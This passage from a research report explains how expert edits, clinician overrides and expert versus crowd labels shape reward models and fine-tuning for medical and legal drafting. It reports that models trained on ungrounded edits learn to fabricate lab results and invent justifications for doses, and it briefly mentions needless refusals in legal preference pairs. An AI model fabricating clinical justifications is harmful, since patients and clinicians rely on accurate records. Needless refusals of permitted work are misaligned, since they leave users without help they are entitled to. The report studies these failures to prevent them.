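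The table shows how often Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave the better legal answer the higher score after DPO training.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using supplied passages | 67.6% |
| Both | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

Ranking the errors by kind helped little until the researchers balanced the lengths of the texts. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they were paired with about 100, so length could easily obscure the intended preference. The researchers had Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter texts to remove the difference.

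Part of the large gain may come from this rewriting. Ministral-8B also rewrote the test pairs, so the trained model could have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten texts. The prompts also changed what some pairs tested, by replacing needless refusals with confident answers that ignored the passages. Accuracy rose less on other material, from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about US housing law and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, where the difference was within the margin of error.

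No lawyers checked the labels. The researchers instead had three more language models label the same answers and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.998 for answering behaviour, 0.771 for correctness and 0.722 for completeness, but only 0.379 for faithfulness. The models gave the same faithfulness label 84.3% of the time. But most answers were fully supported, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement:

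$$\kappa = \frac{0.843 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} = 0.379$$

Franzone and colleagues report that 91.7% of the preference pairs kept their direction when they used the other models' labels. Most of the pairs depended only on whether a model had answered, and 99.8% of these kept their direction. By subtraction, only about 62% of the 263 pairs that depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness did so, and most of the rest became ties. The labels were therefore least stable for the legal content of the answers, where a lawyer's judgement would be most useful.

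Field-level edits can supply part of this classification automatically, because a change in the dose field concerns medication whatever its length. A physician would still have to rate how dangerous the error was, since the field name doesn't show that. At Davis, entering the ratings for a note took a median of 38 seconds, but the physicians were rating drafts from their own visits. Taylor and colleagues also warn that severity scores may differ between departments and institutions, so a hospital would have to calibrate the scores before training on them.

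## Whether an expert's edit is safe to imitate

Suppose the laboratory reports the creatinine of 1.7 only after the model has drafted the discharge record. The model's input gives the patient's age as 84 and weight as 80 kg. On that information, the patient meets one of the label's three criteria, so 5 mg is the right dose. The physician sees the new result and changes the dose to 2.5 mg. The edit is correct, but it is ungrounded because nothing in the model's input supports it.

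Suppose 100 such patients are all over 80 and heavier than 60 kg, and the input contains no creatinine results. The model writes 5 mg for all of them, and physicians who know the results change 30 of the doses to 2.5 mg. SFT on the 100 final records trains the model to write 2.5 mg for about 30% of these patients, but the input doesn't show which ones need it. Always writing 5 mg gives 30 patients the wrong dose, while guessing at this rate gives 42 the wrong dose on average, since 30% of the 70 patients who need 5 mg get 2.5 mg and 70% of the 30 who need 2.5 mg get 5 mg. If the physicians also added the creatinine results to the records, SFT trains the model to fabricate a result that appears to justify the guessed dose.

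Preference training could do even worse, because only the 30 edited records produce pairs, and every pair favours 2.5 mg. The other 70 have no second version to compare. A reward model trained on these pairs would give the lower dose a higher score for all 100 patients, which is wrong for 70 of them.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* gives an example of an invented justification. An AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The clinician who checked the record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. This error may have had other causes, but training on ungrounded edits would encourage more errors like it.

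### How often edits go beyond the input

Jeong and colleagues estimated how common ungrounded edits are in 30,000 patient encounters from an AI scribe in use across the United States between 2023 and 2026. They looked at the part of the note that contains the diagnosis and the plan for treatment. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the flags, which gives

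$$0.57 \times 0.80 = 45.6\%$$

The estimate is rough because only 20 notes were checked. A 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from about 58% to 92%, so the share of notes could be from 33% to 52%. The share could also be higher, because the calculation removes false alarms but does not add the ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by asking three questions.

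| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change medical content? | Clinical: 5 mg becomes 2.5 mg | Non-clinical: a paragraph becomes a list |
| Does the model's input support the change? | Grounded: the creatinine result was in the chart | Ungrounded: the result arrived later |
| Would most clinicians make the change? | Global: correcting a wrong dose | Personal: writing "y.o." for "year old" |

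Clinical edits correct a fact, add missing information, cut unnecessary detail, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. The question about the input applies only to these edits. A clinical edit can still reflect personal habit, since some physicians hedge more than others.

### Training on simulated edits

Hospitals rarely publish real edits, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset of 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified hospital records. Three small open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, used each patient's earlier notes to draft the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in medical content and then in style. The edits are therefore artificial, but the facts they add come from the clinician's summary.

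Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a random sample to be reasonable. But the edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, a much larger change than the physicians made at Davis. A model trained on real edits might learn fewer unsupported facts.

The researchers also used GPT-5.5 as an edit tagger, which split each edited summary into atomic edits and answered the three questions for each one. It labelled 60% of the edits to Llama's drafts as grounded, 28% as ungrounded and 11% as non-clinical. The researchers then made two filtered versions of the training data, one that reverses every ungrounded edit and another that also reverses personal edits. They fine-tuned each model on the raw and on the filtered summaries.

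Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians'. On MEDCON, which measures the overlap in medical concepts, Gemma rose from 0.229 to 0.359, Qwen from 0.253 to 0.380 and Llama from 0.290 to 0.363. But the summaries also became less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, their accuracy against the patients' notes fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama.

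The researchers also removed the ungrounded edits in stages from Qwen's training data.

| Ungrounded edits removed | MEDCON | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| None | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
| All that the tagger found | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

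Removing the ungrounded edits restored most of the lost accuracy and hardly changed MEDCON. MEDCON stayed stable partly because the researchers had deleted unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries before using them as references, so a model could gain little by guessing such claims. Removing the last quarter of the ungrounded edits accounted for more than 40% of the recovery in accuracy, so a filter that misses a quarter of them leaves much of the accuracy loss uncorrected.

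The choice of tagger matters too. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.85, which is still far higher than after training on the raw edits but clearly below the untrained model's accuracy.

Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions without knowing which model had written them. They found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained on grounded edits was better than the untrained model in three cases and equal in six. The model trained on grounded edits with personal edits also removed was better than the untrained model in five cases, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic measures.

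Any text, not only an edit, can teach a model to make things up if its writer has knowledge the model lacks. When the researchers trained the three models on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch, agreement with clinicians again rose and every measure of groundedness fell for all three.

### Personal preferences and local rules

The tagger's labels for grounded edits matched clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the drafts. It agreed with experts on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, or 52%. The sample was split almost evenly between the two labels, so guessing would have done about as well. The experts were unanimous on just 16 of the 25.

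The tagger's unreliability makes it hard to interpret the results of removing personal edits. Qwen and Llama then scored highest on groundedness, but their agreement with clinicians' summaries improved less than with the grounded filter alone. Jeong and colleagues suggest that some edits labelled as personal contain useful information, but many of these may have been global edits that the tagger mislabelled.

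Clinicians differ in what they want from a draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a study of replies to patients' messages in a rural hospital system, found significant differences between individuals and concluded that models need to adapt to each clinician. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Physicians also rewrite each other's work. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians asked to revise summaries of hospital stays to a quality standard changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written summaries and 44.8% in those by other physicians.

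A reward model trained on everyone's edits would give more weight to the preferences of experts who edit more often. Suppose half of a hospital's physicians like lists and half like paragraphs, but those who like lists edit three times as often. Three quarters of the pairs on this point will then favour lists, and the reward model will too. Developers could give each physician equal weight, or include the editor's identity in the reward model's input so that it can learn separate preferences.

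Some edits that look like personal preference follow local rules. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some with AI drafts. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. Such edits are right for a model that serves only the expert's clinic but wrong for one that serves every hospital. If developers put the clinic's rules in the model's input, the model has a basis for the edits and can learn to make them without changing other clinics' drafts.

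The ophthalmologists sometimes edited a draft by telling the model what to change. This took less effort than rewriting it themselves, but it introduced errors. A training record should show whether the expert or the model wrote the new text. Otherwise, an error the expert overlooked would count as a correction.

### From imitation to reward

Jeong and colleagues trained all their models with SFT and did not build a reward model. Their estimate of how many notes contain ungrounded edits still applies to reward modelling because it describes the data. The tagger's error rates also matter to anyone who filters edits before making preference pairs. The drop in Qwen's accuracy from 3.39 to 1.94 does not directly apply to reward models, because they write no text and so cannot invent a laboratory result.

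A reward model can, however, reward a drafting model for inventing details. If physicians' ungrounded edits usually add specific details, the reward model may learn to score such details higher whether or not the input supports them. Reinforcement learning could then make the problem worse than SFT does, because it pushes the drafting model towards whatever scores highest, while SFT pushes it to produce a detail about as often as that detail occurs in the training data. In the apixaban example, a model trained with SFT could write 2.5 mg for 30% of patients, while one trained with reinforcement learning could write it for all of them.

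With a separate reward model, developers can also partly fix the problem by giving that model the chart as it stood when the physician signed the record, including the late creatinine result. The reward model then has the information behind the edit and can learn the real connection between kidney function and dose. But the drafting model still doesn't receive the result, so a high score for 2.5 mg still rewards a lucky guess.

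The best draft would give 5 mg and add that someone should check the creatinine result before signing. Physicians' edits are unlikely to include this reminder, because a physician who makes the correction already knows the result. Developers would have to encourage it another way, for example with a rubric that awards points for naming missing information.

Choosing between two drafts causes a milder form of the problem. A physician who knows the creatinine result will choose the draft with 2.5 mg even if the model guessed the dose. But the physician adds no text, so the model gets no new facts to copy.

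### Why clinicians overrule a recommendation

Filtering discards ungrounded edits. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using the cause of a disagreement to decide which part of the system to change. The paper covers AI systems that recommend treatments, and distinguishes five types of override, defined as a clinician modifying or rejecting a recommendation.

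| Type of override | Why the clinician disagrees | What developers should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that the system does not | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | Has the same information and reaches another conclusion | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave the case out |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The description of the clinic's rules |
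| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

The edit based on the late creatinine result would be a context override. Jeong and colleagues would reverse it before training, while Singh and colleagues would connect the system to the laboratory's results. Connecting the system removes the cause of the error, and a hospital could use a collection of ungrounded edits to see which connections it most needs. But some information, such as a conversation in the corridor, never reaches a computer, so edits based on it still need filtering.

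The role of skill is the most original part of the framework. Singh and colleagues give the example of SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist because they have never started this treatment themselves, an ordinary reward model will conclude that the recommendation is bad. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to change the Bradley-Terry model so that the reliability of a response depends on the clinician's skill $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine:

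$$P(a' \succ a) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(a)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

Here $a$ is the recommended action, $a'$ is what the clinician did instead, and $R$ is the reward. (This $\beta$ is not the one in DPO.) $\beta(\kappa)$ is also the weight of the response in training.

Suppose the 35 clinicians who refer have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept the recommendation have a skill of 0.9, and each response counts in proportion to its weight. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, so accepting the recommendation wins by 15 to 10.5. With $\beta_0 = 2$, the weights are 2.2 and 2.9, and referral wins by 77 to 43.5. The remedy works only if weight rises steeply enough with skill, and the framework has no rule for how steep the rise should be.

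Skill is also not directly observable. Singh and colleagues estimate it from how well the current reward model predicts a clinician's responses, retrain the model with responses weighted by estimated skill, and repeat. They acknowledge that this is circular. A physician who alone notices that a common recommendation is dangerous will get a low skill estimate, because the reward model has learned from everyone else's responses. They propose checking the finished reward model against patient outcomes, but this requires separating the effect of a treatment from that of the illness. They also warn that the weighting can amplify habits that skilled clinicians share, and that once a system stops making a recommendation, it gets no more responses that could show that stopping was a mistake.

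The framework grew out of work on one clinical platform but is still a proposal. In the paper, Singh and colleagues do not train a reward model or test the five types on data, and their override rates for the heart failure drug are illustrative. They say that validation is underway.

Assigning overrides to the right type may be the hardest step, since a referral looks the same whether the clinician doubted the drug or followed a clinic's rule. Asking clinicians for their reasons would help. Clinical decision software often does this when they decline a recommendation, and CDSiC (2025), a US collaborative on such software, has developed a standard list of reasons. For edits to a medical record, even one button for "I have information that is not in the chart" would separate many ungrounded edits from the rest without relying on a language model to infer the reason.

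### What an unedited draft means

Physicians leave most of a draft unchanged, and training methods such as SALT treat the kept text as approved. A physician may have read that text and agreed with it, but may also have been in a hurry or trusted the model too much to check (automation bias). Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, and argue that these acceptances contain almost no information.

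Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often physicians catch errors in AI drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

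These figures suggest how little an unchanged dose might prove. Suppose that 5% of drafted doses are wrong, that physicians miss 70% of the wrong ones, and that they never change a correct one. The chance that an unchanged dose is wrong is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95} = 3.6\%$$

The physician's review lowers the risk that an unchanged dose is wrong only from 5% to 3.6%. If physicians missed 5% of wrong doses, the risk would fall to 0.3%. Changing a dose is much stronger evidence than leaving it unchanged, because under these assumptions every changed dose was wrong.

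The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since the physicians were not treating real patients and may have taken less care. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real clinics, clinicians used few AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. In the AI scribe trial at Davis, however, Taylor and colleagues found errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% of the notes that physicians rated. If such errors were as common in the 143 notes that physicians left unedited, about eight of those notes contained one. The true number may be lower, because physicians may have left these notes alone because they were good.

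Clinicians seem to filter out many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used automated checks to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, and the 1,438 they discarded averaged 0.69. A few subtle errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used, but by at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts. If this pattern held up, a reward model trained on clinicians' decisions would learn to overlook the same omissions.

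An expert may also leave a draft unused without judging it to be bad. In the New York study, the software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages received no response. Clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts. If a developer labeled every unused draft as bad, most of those labels would only show that the message needed no answer.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by looking at what else the physician did. Someone who corrects one dose in a medication list has probably read the nearby lines, so the unchanged doses there deserve more weight than unchanged doses in a record signed seconds after it was opened. A hospital could also plant errors in practice records, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and measure what share each physician catches. It could then give more weight to unchanged text from physicians who catch most of the errors and leave out that from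 physicians who catch very few.

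## Whether experts and crowd workers give different labels

A hospital that can't spare enough physicians to compare discharge records could pay crowd workers, who cost less and are easier to find. Most people can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, but someone who has never read the apixaban label won't know to prefer the record with 2.5 mg, and will probably choose the one with 5 mg if it reads better. Measuring how often experts and crowd workers disagree is hard because experts also disagree with each other.

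### Two groups, the same comparisons

Two experts and two crowd workers judged every comparison in MultiPref, so researchers can compare the two groups. Jha (2026) did this in *Whose Gold?* after noticing that Miranda and colleagues, who created the dataset, had assumed that raters within a group do not vary and had left the question for later work.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the raters in MultiPref, including the experts, were recruited from Prolific rather than from hospitals or law firms. The comparison is therefore between more and less qualified members of one online workforce. Practising physicians might differ from crowd workers more than these experts do.

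Raters could call a comparison a tie or prefer either answer slightly or clearly. Each comparison had two experts and two crowd workers, so a disagreement within either group left no majority. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner.

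The result depends heavily on how one counts split votes. If every split counts as a tie, the groups name opposite winners in 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons, which is the same 265 or so reversals divided by a larger total. If a split instead counts as a win for answer A whenever one of the two raters chose it, the figure rises to 29.8%, but much of the increase comes from the rule itself.

Some reversals would occur even if experts and crowd workers had identical preferences. Suppose that 80% of the people in either group would choose answer A and 20% would choose B. Two raters from the same group then agree on A with probability 0.64 and on B with probability 0.04. Among comparisons where both groups are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

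$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{(0.64 + 0.04)^2} = 11\%$$

That is more than Jha found, although many real comparisons are less evenly contested. A fair baseline would compare pairs of experts with other pairs of experts on the same items, which MultiPref can't provide. Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, comes close, because the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged the same answers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and opposite winners 8.5% of the time. So two groups with some claim to expertise differed about as often as experts and crowd workers did.

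The models' win rates are better evidence of a systematic difference between experts and crowd workers. Replacing expert labels with crowd labels changed the win rates of the six models in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, random disagreement on single items would produce a spread of roughly one point. The two groups probably have somewhat different preferences, but the 9.2% figure overstates the difference.

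### Why a ranking can hide the difference

Experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. In MT-Bench, the authors and the recruited experts also agreed on the order of its six models. The groups in each study could still have disagreed on individual comparisons, because a win rate is an average, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

Physicians and crowd workers can give two models the same win rates while disagreeing on every comparison. In an extreme case, each model writes half of its records accurately but plainly, and the other half fluently but with a wrong dose. Every comparison pairs an accurate record from one model with a fluent one from the other. If physicians always choose the accurate record and crowd workers always choose the fluent one, both groups give each model a win rate of 50%. However, a reward model trained on the physicians'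 choices would learn to reward correct doses, while one trained on the crowd workers' choices would learn to reward fluent prose.

Jha also calculated how much of the stability was luck. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places when the labels changed. With six models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one changes rank is 28%. It rises to 86% with ten models and 99.97% with twenty.

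Reward models also average over many labels, so not every reversed label does damage. If experts always prefer a certain kind of answer and 9.2% of the labels point the other way at random, the best-fitting difference in scores is

$$\log \frac{0.908}{0.092} = 2.3$$

which still puts the answers in the right order. The damage comes from reversals that cluster. If crowd workers are right about structure and clarity but regularly miss wrong doses, the reward model will learn their mistake about doses, however small a share of all comparisons it affects.

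Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between groups but did not train any to test this. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of reward models trained separately on expert and crowd labels, although MultiPref would allow it. Researchers tend to mix the groups instead. *ResponseRank*, for example, drew one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each training pair to imitate typical preference data, so about half the labels came from crowd workers. Few other datasets would support the comparison. In PRISM, for instance, only one person rated each conversation.

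### Judges that lean towards the crowd

Developers often use a language model to judge answers, and they justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with people. Jha tested whether the agreement rate depends on which people the judge is compared with. Three models judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The table covers the comparisons in which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

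| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts. The differences were smaller (2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points) over the whole sample, which includes comparisons where the judge changed its verdict, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. Details of the set-up had larger effects. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons. In another test, one judge gave the same verdict only 47.2% of the time when only the output format changed.

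It is not known why the judges lean towards the crowd's labels. Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the judges' verdicts. If that were right, more consistent judges should have leaned more, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that developers trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but too little of the training data is public to check. The risk for a hospital is that a judge with a good record on crowd labels agrees less well with its physicians. If that judge labels the hospital's training data, the reward model will learn from preferences that lean towards the crowd.

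### Professional translators and crowd workers

Translation researchers found a much larger gap several years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had people evaluate translations from ten sources, both machine systems and human translators, in each of two language pairs. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and another group of professionals marked every error with its type and severity. A major error counted 5 points against a translation and most minor errors counted 1.

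This study's recommended method changes both who judges and what they have to record, so its performance doesn't by itself prove that experts judge better, though people often cite the study as proof. The scores from professionals who only gave scores make it possible to separate the two effects. The table shows how closely each ranking of the ten sources matches the ranking from error marking, using Kendall's tau calculated from the published ranks (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

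| Raters and format | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Professionals and crowd workers using the same scale ranked translations very differently in Chinese–English and moderately differently in English–German. Professionals produced nearly the same ranking with either format, so expertise affected rankings much more than format did. In Chinese–English, professionals put both human translations at the top, but crowd workers placed one of them seventh out of ten. Crowd workers' average marks also varied less, ranging from 4.85 to 5.31 across the ten English–German sources, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for professionals.

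Format made a bigger difference for single segments, which matter more to a reward model. The correlation between professionals' scores and professionals' error marks was only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues used separate groups of translators for the two tasks, so part of that disagreement reflects differences between people. The comparison between professionals and crowd workers is also imperfect, because each segment had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. No crowd workers marked errors, so the study can't show whether a more demanding format would have brought them closer to the professionals.

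Crowd workers may not notice what is wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by Castilho and colleagues across 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and edited them very little. The researchers thought that people without training in translation overlook subtle differences and accept a draft that is hard to fix. If so, a lack of edits from a crowd worker is even weaker evidence of quality than a lack of edits from a hurried physician.

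Translation researchers have since built on the professional standard. *MQM-APE* (2024) calls error marking a common gold standard. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) used 35 professional translators for its reference labels and kept them separate from 82 assessors who needed no translation experience. The professionals had to pass an editing test, which included checking facts in the source, and then an interview. This is a much stricter screen than a degree because it tests the skill that the task requires.

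### A crowd that matched the expert

Crowd workers can give mostly the same labels as an expert. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, recruited German speakers on Prolific to identify hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments. Six of the eight recruits passed a qualification test. An expert then labelled 120 of the same comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd workers were unanimous.

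Several features of the task made agreement easier. Unlike checking a dose, recognising hostility in one's own language takes no professional training. The questions were also fairly simple. A pilot asked one vague, general question, and agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). The researchers then replaced it with two yes-or-no questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In later rounds, agreement by a similar measure was 0.43 to 0.49. The rounds covered different comments, so the new questions may not explain the whole increase.

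The 88.3% is also for agreement with the majority label of at least three people. Only the evaluation comments had several labels, while the 3,800 training comments had one each. The expert's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 with the majority and averaged 0.65 with individual workers. A developer who pays for one label per pair shouldn't expect the reliability that a study reports for its majority vote. The study had only one expert, so it cannot show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

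### How often experts agree with each other

A crowd worker who disagrees with a physician may not be wrong if physicians often disagree with each other. The largest public record of such disagreement comes from HealthBench, for which physicians marked whether AI answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion did not all agree.

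Physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all the judgements were "met", so two physicians who marked at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

Other physicians show similar levels of agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, measured agreement with a balanced F1 score, which weights "met" and "not met" equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. Two Japanese physicians scored 0.756, compared with 0.728 for the original physicians on overlapping cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of mostly residents with a more senior group on 82,500 decisions and found "substantial but non-uniform" agreement.

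Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in the labels to which physician was judging and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8% comes from particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians would hardly change the rate of disagreement, so a developer can't resolve it by dropping a few bad raters.

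Individual differences were much larger in mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on what the scales meant. Reliability for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists differed least on answers about ADHD and most on those about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could be most dangerous.

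The lowest figure was for whether the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. According to the interviews, they differed because the first psychiatrist wanted every answer to state that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

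Pairwise preferences would remove some of this disagreement, because a rater's strictness affects both answers equally, but they would also hide the reason for the disagreement. The strict psychiatrist would have no preference between two answers that both omit the disclaimer.

A second mental health study, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), had similar results. Eight to ten experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session. The reliability of one expert's score was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on the fifth. On the first four scales, the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.79 to 0.84. Averaging the scores of enough experts can therefore give a stable result even when any two of them disagree, but that average may describe an approach that none of them would choose.

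Experts may agree more when they describe what an answer does than when they rate how good it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 answers to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the person, 0.69 on how much it offered another way to see the problem, and only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the person's view.

### Error, missing information and professional judgement

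The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If two physicians disagree about the apixaban dose and both can see the patient's age, weight and creatinine, one of them has made a mistake, because the drug label specifies the correct dose for those values. But they can disagree about how firmly to state an uncertain diagnosis without either being wrong.

Some disagreement arises because experts overlook things, which a reviewer can often fix without any change of opinion. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed existing error annotations, including their own earlier ones, and this improved the annotations. Experts can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same difficult biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data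 can't show how much of the 81.8% is due to such inconsistency.

Physicians seem to disagree more when a question lacks information than when the medical answer is uncertain. Physicians had separately labelled the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the uncertainty was medical, but 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out something a physician would need to know. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit a real uncertainty, but fill in missing facts differently. If a chart lacks the creatinine result, one physician may assume healthy kidneys and accept a 5 mg dose while another assumes poor kidney function and rejects it. Adding the result would resolve the dispute better than adding a third physician. Still, the distinction between missing information and medical uncertainty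 explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Looking things up can also narrow the gap between experts and crowd workers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), annotators had to use a search engine whenever a comparison involved checking facts, and could consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. A crowd worker who finds the apixaban label can apply its three criteria as well as a physician can. But the worker first has to suspect that the dose is wrong, and knowing which details to check is a large part of a physician's expertise.

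When experts disagree because their professional judgement differs, they disagree in the same direction case after case and can explain why. The psychiatrists' ratings fit this description. One psychiatrist cared most about avoiding harm, another about whether the person would keep seeking help, and the third about cultural context. Differences of judgement may also explain why the most senior lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed less with the intended ranking. To identify such differences among its own staff, a hospital could give two physicians who disagree any missing information, show each the other's reason, and ask both again a few weeks later. Any disagreement that remains is probably a difference of judgement or a personal preference of the kind that also shows up in edits.

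Ordinary users seem to disagree more often because their tastes differ than because an answer contains errors. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed comparisons from MultiPref and found that 38% involved the length of the answers, 20% an ambiguous request and only 14% errors in an answer. Their sample was small and contained mostly everyday requests. Errors probably cause a larger share of disagreements about medical records, where a rater has more chances to miss one.

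### What one score does with a split vote

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives each answer one number, whatever the reason for the disagreement. If a share $q$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference is

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

When 70% of labels prefer A ($q = 0.7$), the difference between the two records' reward scores is 0.85. The difference is the same whether every physician picks A 70% of the time, 70% of physicians always pick A and the rest never do, or the 30% who reject A are the only ones who noticed that it contains a wrong dose. In the last case, the reward model scores the dangerous record higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the drafting model towards writing records like it.

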